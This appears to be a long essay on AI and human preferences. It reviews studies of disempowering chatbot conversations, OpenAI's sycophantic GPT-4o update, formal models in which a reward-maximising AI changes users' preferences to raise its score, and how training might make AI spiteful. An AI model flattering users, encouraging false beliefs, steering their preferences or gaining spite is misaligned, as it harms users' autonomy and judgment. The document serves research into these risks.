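Two other trials asked whether people who use chatbots for personal matters end up better off: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which studied sustained contact with AI. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, neither trial found a lasting benefit to psychological or social health.

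These results weaken the argument that people who keep using a chatbot must be benefiting from it. But they don't show that the chatbot made people dependent, and an activity such as reading novels can be worth choosing even if it doesn't change well-being scores.

Phang and colleagues (2025) looked at dependence more directly in *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, which combined a randomised trial with data on ordinary use. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made them dependent, or people who were already lonely or struggling may have used it more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to heavy or light use for a long time, then see how they managed without the AI.

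### What users approve of in real conversations

In trials, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read users' messages. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's true values, the researchers mainly measured three kinds of potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to it.

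- **Reality distortion:** The AI encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** The user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** The user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that involve their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote.

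Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

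The researchers rated reliance and dependency separately from disempowerment, as a factor that might make it more likely. In the severe cases, users said they couldn't get through the day without the AI, or asked it whether to shower or eat first. Some were distressed by limits on how many messages they could send. About a quarter of the users in moderate or severe cases seemed to have no other support, having lost or rejected it. This is better evidence that dependence exists than anything in the experiments. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the AI had caused it. People who were already in crisis might say the same things when they first use a chatbot.

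Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. They suggest this might reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

The ratings may mean that users want to be disempowered, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Someone who asks for help with a breakup message might give a thumbs-up to an AI that writes the whole message, yet prefer one that helps them work out what they want to say. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. They also rate an answer before they have seen how it affects them. The ratings show only that users often don't find these conversations unpleasant.

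The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Among the 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% showed a user adopting a false belief and 0.018% showed a user acting against their own values. People in the second group often sent messages the AI had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

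In the rated sample, approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or had adopted value judgments that weren't their own. This is weak evidence that people stop liking such help once they see what it does, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so the ratings were almost bound to be low. The ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, and they were above average. Most of those users went on believing them and had no reason to give a low rating to an AI that they thought had told them the truth.

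### What happens when developers train on approval

Training an AI on users' approval may make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs during training, would push in that direction. They generated 3,600 artificial prompts designed to tempt an AI into disempowering answers and kept the 360 that most often did so. They then gave these to a reward model that had been trained, Anthropic-style, to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

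For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers, and another Claude model judged which of them were disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Increasing N shows the effect of selecting more strongly for high scores. Suppose half of all answers are disempowering and N is 4. A reward model that always scored disempowering answers lower than others would pick one only when all four were disempowering, about 6% of the time. One that always scored them higher would pick one about 94% of the time, and one that showed no preference either way would pick one 50% of the time.

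The actual reward model behaved much like the indifferent one, in that selecting for higher scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is mildly reassuring, given that users' thumbs-up ratings leaned toward such answers, and it fits with the fact that raters who supply training data usually judge answers by the developer's criteria. But this reward model would also do little to reduce disempowerment. The prompts were unrealistic, and the judging was noisy. The judge sometimes passed one answer and failed another with the same advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

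OpenAI had already tried giving users' ratings a larger role. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

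The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The complaints are also evidence against the idea that people want as much flattery as they can get. The users who liked the update in testing and those who objected after release may have been different people. But people who like flattery in a brief trial can also tire of it after a few days of constant praise, and a developer who collects only quick ratings would miss that change.

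## Preferences shaped by circumstances or by the AI itself

People's preferences depend partly on what they think they can get. Philosophers and economists have debated this for decades, mostly in connection with poverty and the position of women, because a government that satisfies people's preferences may give little to those who have learned to expect little. An AI that aims to satisfy preferences would have the same fault. It could also change its users' preferences, which might make its objective easier to meet.

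### Sour grapes and accepted deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses an old fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or harmful circumstances. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox can't reach the ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts.

Elster criticizes a version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never have them, so his preference is a poor justification for the fence.

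The fox may falsely believe the grapes are sour, in which case one bite would correct him. Or his tastes may have changed, so that even ripe grapes are now too sharp for him and he has no mistake to correct. Similarly, accurate information can help people who rely on an AI and underestimate how well they would cope alone, but it may do nothing for those who no longer care about coping alone.

The fox in the fable of the sour grapes wanted the grapes at first, but Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with people who come to accept deprivation and ask for little. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article about young people who turned down higher education, calls this self-abnegation. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She proposes a list of central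 capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and acknowledges that it includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should ensure that people have these capabilities but leave them free not to use them.

Gabriel argues that adaptive preferences are a reason not to align AI with revealed preferences, because the AI could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Suppose a careers assistant learns from the job applications of women in a town where engineering firms have never hired women. Few women there apply to these firms, so the assistant infers that they don't want to be engineers and stops showing them the vacancies.

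### Objections to the label

Adjusting one's preferences to circumstances is often sensible, as when a runner with a ruined knee takes up swimming and comes to prefer it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. Some philosophers go further, arguing that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. They consider an adaptive preference sound if the person endorses it on reflection, as the runner might endorse her preference for swimming. But people can also endorse irrational preferences, so defenders of this view have to say what kind of reflection counts.

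This defence applies to much reliance on AI. A man who loses his sight and comes to prefer having an AI assistant read his letters aloud has adapted to something he can't change. The defence is weaker when somebody could change the circumstances, and weaker still when the AI caused them.

Serene Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* objects that describing oppressed people as lacking autonomy insults them and invites others to overrule them. People usually defer to someone's choices about her own life because they regard her as autonomous. If oppression removes autonomy by definition, they lose that reason to defer to oppressed people. Khader gives the example of a girl who leaves school and accepts a marriage her parents propose, because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school and marriage offers some security. Policymakers who blame her low aspirations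 will overlook the missing jobs, and if they prevent the marriage without offering anything else, they take away her best option.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but rejects Elster's view that they are irrational and form unconsciously. She defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't support it, and that they might change after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. She also warns outsiders not to mistake the best of a bad set of options for what someone would choose from a better set, or an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

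The reviewer replies that Khader infers what autonomy is from what it would be harmful or disrespectful to tell people. A statement that someone lacks autonomy might be unkind but true. *Disability, rationality, and justice* argues instead that a preference can be a poor guide to what justice requires without its holder being irrational. That removes part of the insult, but the chapter still classes all adaptive preferences as non-autonomous, the label Khader wants to avoid.

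*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends preference satisfaction by arguing that its critics misunderstand what a preference is. A choice shows how someone ranks the available options, not how they would rank better ones. On this view, the girl who marries early can still prefer a world with good jobs, and she is badly off because she can't have it. This reply works for people who would still choose the better option, but not for those who have stopped wanting it.

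Khader's warning applies to people who seem dependent on chatbots, some of whom appear to have no other support. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist hasn't necessarily come to prefer chatbots to therapists. Taking the chatbot away would leave them without support, so anyone who wants to help should first find out what other support they could get.

### When the AI changes the preferences

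Poverty and AI can both shape what people want, but an AI often has a score to maximise, and one way to raise it is to make the user easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Stuart Russell co-wrote, formulates this problem mathematically.

Carroll and colleagues start with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They let the person change as well. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change the person's θ. The AI still tries to maximise a total score, but its designers now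 have to decide which θ's reward function to use at each step.

Suppose an assistant can either teach a user to manage their own affairs or manage those affairs for them. Teaching leaves the user's preferences unchanged and scores 6 by those preferences. Taking over makes the user like dependence, and it scores 9 by their new preferences but 2 by their old ones.

| | By the original preferences | By the preferences that result |
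|---|---|---|
| Teach | 6 | 6 |
| Take over | 2 | 9 |

If the designers tell the AI to serve the preferences that result, it takes over, because 9 is more than 6. If they tell it to serve the original preferences, it teaches, because 6 is more than 2. The AI knows everything about the user in both cases, so learning more wouldn't settle which instruction is right.

Scoring each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment can reward an AI for changing those preferences. Suppose scores are daily and taking over changes the user's preferences after the first day. Taking over then scores 2 on the first day and 9 on every later day, while teaching scores 6 a day. Teaching is ahead by 12 to 11 after two days, but taking over leads by 20 to 18 after three. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which a person's preferences can change only once and permanently. They prove that if the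 average score available after the change is higher than any available without it, an AI that uses moment-by-moment scoring and plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column shows how each applies to the assistant, assuming that the assistant plans at least three days ahead unless the objective forbids it, and that the user's preferences would stay the same without the assistant.

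| Objective | Preferences that do the scoring | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | Takes over |
| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | Takes over |
| Initial reward | Those the user has at the start | Teaches |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the AI | Teaches |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Teaches |
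| Myopic reward | Those of the present, with no planning ahead | Teaches |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Teaches or does nothing |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is closer to optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain sycophancy.

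Four objectives lead the assistant to teach, but each fails in other cases. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them at first, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he wants to see nothing else. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, an AI following the initial reward objective would try to keep him one, and would try to change his mind back if he later changed it.

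Initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would still have the ambition if the AI did nothing.

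A myopic AI, which looks only one step ahead, can't carry out long plans to change anyone, but it may cause harm that appears only later. For example, it keeps serving clickbait because clickbait gets clicks immediately, even though users later trust the site less. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allowed was to do nothing.

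### The same numbers with a welcome change

Suppose the assistant chooses music. Familiar songs leave the user's taste unchanged and score 6. Opera bores them at first and scores 2 by their old taste, but they come to love it and then score it 9. The four objectives that led the assistant to teach now lead it to play familiar songs forever. Many people would be sorry to have missed a change like this, and much of education depends on such changes.

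The numbers are the same as before, so any rule that allows the opera and forbids the takeover must consider something besides the scores and which preferences produced them. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, in which changing the story but not the mathematics can make the AI's influence seem welcome.

They propose ParetoUD as a way to avoid deciding which influence is legitimate. Under this objective, an AI may follow a policy only if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that

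expected score of the policy by R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by R_θ

for every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another.

Suppose doing nothing scores 3 by the user's original preferences. Taking over scores only 2, so it fails, and the opera fails for the same reason. Teaching passes by the original preferences, but it must also pass by the dependent preferences, because the AI could have produced them. If a dependent user would rate teaching at 0 and doing nothing at 1, teaching fails too. The user who wants lessons then can't have them, because of preferences they don't hold and may never hold.

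Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. The paper also assumes that the AI knows people's preferences and how those preferences change. A real system would have to learn both, which would add to the difficulty.

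### Limits on influence

Later work has tried to say which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly overstated, because the AI must choose something better if any permitted policy is better by one set of preferences and no worse by the rest. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI will inevitably shape preferences and propose five limits on how it does so.

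- **Inner coherence:** The AI doesn't create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and their goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** At the end of the period, the person isn't too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The AI doesn't increase the factual errors that affect what the person prefers.
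- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it protects their future options.

Several of these would permit a complete takeover. A user who has come to fully prefer dependence may have no inner conflict left, and will count as endorsing what happened, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's final preferences. Bounded influence treats a new taste for opera the same as a takeover if both change the user equally. Empowerment comes closest to distinguishing them, since losing the ability to run one's life removes more options than acquiring a taste for opera. But this limit weakens as the AI becomes more certain of what the user wants, and a contentedly dependent user may leave it little doubt.

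Kanwal and Tran's framework leaves the thresholds and the baseline for others to choose. They point out that the right baseline varies, and that for an AI teaching assistant it might be a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. They also accept that comparing the AI with no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence, because leaving those preferences alone may be the worse choice.

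### What a test of legitimate change would have to supply

A test would need to consider how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, developers have to understand what caused the shift before deciding whether to follow it. If someone's later answers come from thinking harder about the information, an AI should probably give them more weight. If the answers vary at random, it should use a method that tolerates noise. For the assistant, the relevant facts include whether it told the user what they stood to lose and whether the user could have stopped at any time.

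People also have preferences about being changed. In a survey, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they feared bias. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such preferences directly, because its reward functions score what happens, not changes in preferences. Adding them would let a user welcome new music but refuse to be made dependent. But the AI could change these preferences too, so the test would need a rule for whether later consent cancels an earlier refusal.

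It would also need to judge the result by a standard that doesn't come from the new preferences. One candidate is the user's ability to manage without the assistant, but choosing it means deciding that this ability matters even if the user no longer values it. Whoever applies the standard would have to measure what the user can do, and ask what they want, before the assistant takes over, because afterwards the user may be satisfied and unable to say what they have lost.

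## Preferences that others should suffer

Preferring dependence mostly harms the person who has the preference, but in the second test case the harm falls on someone else. A preference is antisocial only if the person wants someone to be worse off for its own sake. Several similar motives don't quite fit this definition.

### Why someone might welcome another person's loss

Suppose a man finds a scratch on his new car and his neighbour isn't sorry. She could have any of these motives.

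| Motive | Her attitude to the scratch | Is it antisocial? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | She enjoys seeing him upset | Yes |
| Spite | She wants things to go badly for him, even if she never sees it | Yes |
| Envy | She can't bear that his car is better than hers | Yes, if she wants the damage even though it does nothing for her own car |
| Pride in being ahead | She likes having the best car in the street | Yes, on the same condition |
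| Retribution | He killed her hedge last year and she thinks he deserves it | Yes, unless she only wants to deter him |
| Indifference | She made the scratch while squeezing past with her shopping and doesn't care | No |

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a Center on Long-Term Risk report on how AI systems might come to want harm, uses "spite" in a broader sense. It counts anyone as spiteful who is, at least under some conditions, "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences", so the term includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group.

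Envy and pride are the hardest of these preferences to classify. Someone who envies her neighbour's better car would be just as satisfied if she had a better car herself. But if she can't have one, she would rather his were damaged, even though she would gain nothing else from it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell groups envy and pride with sadism as "negative altruism", deriving happiness purely from other people's reduced wellbeing. He thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. This is a second-hand story about one man just after a disaster, so it illustrates the preference but isn't evidence of how common it is.

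People seldom act as if deterrence were the point of retribution, according to a 2019 review cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, although they often defend it as a deterrent. They match the punishment to the offence more than to what would prevent another, and in economic games they take revenge on partners they will never meet again. Much retribution therefore fits the definition of antisocial, although many people would call it justice. Whether an AI should count it is a separate question.

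Indifference to others' suffering probably causes more everyday harm than any of the other attitudes. A burglar, for example, wants the jewellery and doesn't care whether the owner suffers. An AI could often find a harmless way to give such a person what they want, but it can't do this for a sadist, because a sadist wants the harm itself.

### Russell's formula for caring, envy and pride

Russell separates a person's own wellbeing, such as warmth, food and safety, from their feelings about how others are doing. Let w_A and w_B be the wellbeing of two people, A and B. If A cares about B with weight C, A's utility is w_A + C × w_B. A is kind if C is positive, selfish if it is 0, and sadistic or malicious if it is negative.

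Envy makes A unhappy in proportion to how far B is ahead, and pride makes A happy in proportion to how far A is ahead. With weights E and P, that gives:

U_A = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

U_A = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B

The second line collects the terms. If envy and pride together outweigh caring, the number in front of w_B is negative, and A gains when B loses.

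Suppose C = 0.2, E = 0.2 and P = 0.1. Then U_A = 1.3 × w_A − 0.1 × w_B. If B loses 10 points of wellbeing and A's own wellbeing stays the same, A loses 2 points of utility from caring about B but gains 2 from reduced envy and 1 from increased pride. Although A is mildly kind, A's utility rises by 1 point overall. A would sacrifice up to about 0.77 points of wellbeing to make B lose 10.

An AI that only watched A's choices couldn't tell that A was kind. Dividing a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the choices it leads to, and dividing this one by 1.3 gives w_A − 0.077 × w_B, which is the utility function of a mild sadist who feels no envy or pride. Russell similarly points out that someone who cares a lot but is envious is hard to distinguish from someone who cares only a little. Designers who wanted an AI to respect A's kindness and ignore A's envy would need to know the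 two weights separately.

The formula also applies envy and pride at the same time, whoever is ahead, although people usually feel envy when they are behind and pride when they are ahead. If each term applies only then, A's utility is 1.2 × w_A when B is ahead, because caring and envy cancel out, and 1.1 × w_A + 0.1 × w_B when A is ahead. A then never gains from B's loss. The weight on w_B is still negative for someone who cares less, with C = 0.05 for example, but it takes more envy and pride to make a kind person gain from others' losses than the original formula implies.

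Envy and pride cause trouble even when nobody wishes anyone harm. Russell borrows the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of positional goods, such as an Olympic medal or a prestigious degree, which people value partly because others have less of them. One person can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so an AI that helps one user rise must lower someone else's position.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

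Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people will give up money to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put participants in groups of four, separated by screens, and had them bet to build up money. Two players in each group also received gifts only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew about the gifts. These two started the next stage with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6.

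Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money. Burning a pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. The players decided only once, anonymously and at the same time, and nobody could make money by burning.

The main sample was 116 people, mostly students, at Warwick University in 1998. Of these, 62.5% burned someone's money, and on average players lost 48.7% of their earnings. Confusion explains little of the burning. Some participants were also told aloud that burning couldn't earn them anything. Of those who heard this and understood the game, 58% still burned money.

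Russell's formula predicts that burning depends on the price. If money stands for wellbeing, person A with the weights above would burn at 2 or 5 pence per pound but not at 10 or 25, because the most A would pay is about 7.7 pence. But the share of Zizzo and Oswald's participants who burned did not vary with the price. The average amount burned fell clearly only at 25 pence, from about £5.64 to about £3.15. Zizzo and Oswald had expected that price to stop the burning.

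How much players burned also depended on whether the victim deserved the money, which the formula has no term for. Players who had received no gifts burned roughly an extra pound of another player's money for every extra pound that player had been given. They objected less to money that others had won by betting. This looks more like anger at unfairness than a wish for anyone to suffer, although the players still paid to make someone poorer and got nothing back.

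The players with gifts behaved differently, apparently because they expected the others to attack them. One wrote of the other players, "So I fried them first". Everyone decided at the same time, so burning didn't protect anyone and was a kind of revenge in advance.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random afterwards. This removed the reason for advance revenge, because if a player's decisions counted, nobody else's did. Almost half of the participants still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings, so expecting an attack explains at most part of the behavior. About three in four participants seemed to target people according to how rich they were, which fits either envy or a sense of fairness.

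### Destruction with nothing to gain

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove fairness as a motive too. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to fill in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. The students worked in anonymous pairs that stayed together throughout, and each student was randomly assigned one, two or three questionnaires per round. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, without gaining or losing any money by doing so. The questionnaires took up most of the session, which made it less likely that students would destroy money just because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

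In the open version, students could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, they also lost a random amount between €0 and €1.60 each round, so they usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused.

Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Destruction soon became rare in the open version but showed no sign of falling in the hidden one. In both, it jumped in the final round, when partners could no longer retaliate. The difference between the versions suggests that people held back out of fear of retaliation rather than kindness.

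Students' earnings made no noticeable difference to how much money they destroyed. If they had been trying to catch up with richer partners, those who had earned least should have destroyed most. The size of a student's loss in the previous round made no noticeable difference either. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people get an emotional pleasure from being nasty, but they accept that some students may have wanted to be ahead, or may have expected their partner to destroy their money too.

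It is hard to say how common this pleasure is. The 39.4% is a share of decisions, so it could come from a few students who destroyed money in every round or from many who did so occasionally. Destroying money was also free, so even a very weak motive would have been enough. Some students may have done it because they were bored with rating advertisements.

*The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) reports a later experiment in which destruction again cost money. Both players in a pair received the same amount, and each had one chance to pay to reduce the other's. Players destroyed more when the money might have been lost by chance anyway. Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference, because there was only one round. Perhaps people feel less guilty about a loss that might have happened without them.

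### Punishing people who cooperate

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) describes an experiment in which people punished players who had helped them. The researchers ran the same game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. If everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, but each player always earned more by keeping their own tokens and benefiting from the others' contributions.

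After seeing the contributions, players could punish each other. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the victim three. Groups played ten rounds, and players never learned who had punished them.

Much of the punishment fell on players who held back, but in every city some players also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Students in Boston did this least and students in Muscat most. In some cities, players punished generous contributors as harshly as those who held back. Contributions were low where punishing contributors was common. They averaged 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and 5.7 in Athens, and across the 16 cities the rank correlation between punishing contributors and average contributions was −0.90.

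Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, a name based on who is punished rather than why, and only some of the possible motives are antisocial preferences. The paper's main explanation is revenge. In the sample as a whole, players who had been punished in one round punished contributors more in the next, as if they blamed the people most likely to have punished them. The pattern was statistically clear in seven of the 16 cities and weak or absent in the others. Some players may have wanted to push contributors into giving even more. Others may have enjoyed dominating people, or resented contributors for making them look bad.

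Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and benefit fraud, and where the rule of law was weaker. The students aren't representative of their countries, and the comparison doesn't show what caused the differences. Still, designers have reason to be careful with estimates from a single country, particularly since most earlier research of this kind took place where antisocial punishment is rarest.

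The motive for punishing people who don't contribute to a group is also hard to interpret. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found that people with a stronger preference for equal incomes were more willing to punish non-contributors. An observer who saw only that someone had paid to make another person poorer could easily assume malice when the motive was a wish for equality.

### Everyday sadism

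None of these games measures whether people enjoy another's suffering. Psychologists have tried to measure this by comparing people who score high and low on sadism questionnaires. In 2013, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus offered participants a choice of unpleasant tasks, one of which was killing insects in a grinding machine. People with more sadistic personalities were more willing to kill the insects, which the machine secretly spared. In another experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, and those with more sadistic personalities were more willing to do dull work for the chance to hurt the opponent.

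The willingness to work to cause an opponent discomfort is the strongest evidence in the study that some people want others to suffer, since someone who was merely indifferent would have no reason to make the effort. But because a study of this kind compares people with each other, it can show that some take more pleasure in cruelty than others, not how many people in the general population would cause serious suffering.

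### What small stakes can and can't show

The money games show that many people will anonymously make a stranger poorer, but the games are much weaker evidence that many people want others to suffer. Losing 80 cents is a nuisance, and someone willing to inflict that loss might be horrified at the thought of breaking the stranger's arm. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks few people have a general, unconditional preference for inflicting great harm on others.

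The games could also underestimate malice. Participants face anonymous strangers they have no reason to hate, while in life people want to hurt a former partner, a rival or an enemy. The Center describes the wish to punish wrongdoers as ubiquitous, and the wish to seriously harm members of other groups as more widespread than general spite. It believes that hatred of other groups played a large part in historical genocides and war crimes. Experiments with a few pounds at stake cannot measure how many people would act on a wish to do serious harm.

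The experimental setting may also encourage destruction. Participants who are given a way to destroy money, and little else to do, might take this as an invitation to use it. Zizzo and Oswald used the neutral word "eliminate" and did not instruct anyone to destroy money, but participants may still have felt that doing nothing was a strange way to take part.

The effect of concealment seems most likely to carry over to AI. Students destroyed money more than four times as often when their partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible. An AI acting for its user could make harm just as hard to trace, though the experiments don't show how willing people would be to cause serious harm.

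### Could an AI learn spite from human feedback?

An AI could serve a spiteful user without being spiteful itself, and Russell intends his machines to work this way. In one of his examples, a robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what the family wants to eat but doesn't become a vegetarian. When the family lends it to the neighbours, it cooks meat for them. Russell argues that a well-designed machine that learned the preferences of sadistic demons wouldn't behave like a demon.

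The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned that an AI might acquire spite of its own. This would be worse than indifference, because a spiteful AI might cause suffering deliberately. It would also have less reason to settle conflicts. Suppose two AIs fight and each loses 10 points of what it wants. An AI that cares only about its own results counts this as a loss of 10. One that also gives its opponent's results a weight of −0.5 counts it as a loss of only 5, because it gains 5 points from the opponent's loss.

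The Center describes four ways in which training could produce spite. A reputation for spite might make other AIs give way. An AI might score well in competitive training by harming its rivals. It might pick up spite from human examples and feedback. Training might also accidentally turn a narrow habit of retaliation into a general one.

Suppose developers training an AI with human feedback ask people to write sample negotiations, and the writers often retaliate against a stubborn opponent even when it gains them nothing. An AI trained to imitate these samples would get a better score when it retaliates too. Ratings could have the same effect if raters prefer answers in which the offender suffers. The AI might then come to want its opponents to suffer, because an AI with that goal would reliably produce the behaviour that training rewards.

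Even people who aren't spiteful can give examples that push an AI toward spite. Negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's, so their examples may contain more hostility than they feel. Because vengefulness is much more common than general spite, learning from people's examples seems more likely to teach an AI to want wrongdoers punished than to make it hostile to everyone.

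The argument is speculative at each step. Developers may well tell raters to penalise vindictive answers. Even if raters' judgments contain spite, an AI could learn to write vindictively when asked without wanting others to suffer. The Center has no experiment in which human feedback made an AI spiteful, and says it is very unclear how the goals of a badly aligned AI would relate to anything its developers can control.

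It nevertheless suggests precautions that take little effort, such as removing spiteful examples from the data and telling people what kinds of behaviour to demonstrate. But developers may want an AI to punish cheating in order to deter it, and nobody yet has a good test for whether an AI punishes for that reason or because it wants the cheat to suffer. Rivals might also offer worse terms to an AI they believe to be free of spite. The Center expects this effect to be small, but rates efforts to reduce spite as only moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

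## Leaving harmful preferences out of the objective

An AI that serves many people has to combine their preferences, and the simplest way is to add up their utilities. Suppose a crowd would enjoy watching a man suffer. He would lose 100 points of utility, and each spectator would gain 1. An AI that maximises the total would prevent the suffering if there were 99 spectators but arrange it if there were 101, even though each spectator would enjoy it only slightly.

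One remedy is a preference filter, a rule for removing or discounting certain preferences before satisfying or adding up the rest. People who favour filters disagree about which preferences to remove and what entitles anyone to remove them.

### Why adding preferences doesn't rule out cruelty

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, reprint an essay in which he restates it. Applied to an AI's objective, it needs three assumptions:

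- Each person's preferences are consistent enough to have a utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind.
- The AI's ranking of outcomes is equally consistent.
- If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the AI ranks A above B. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The AI's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

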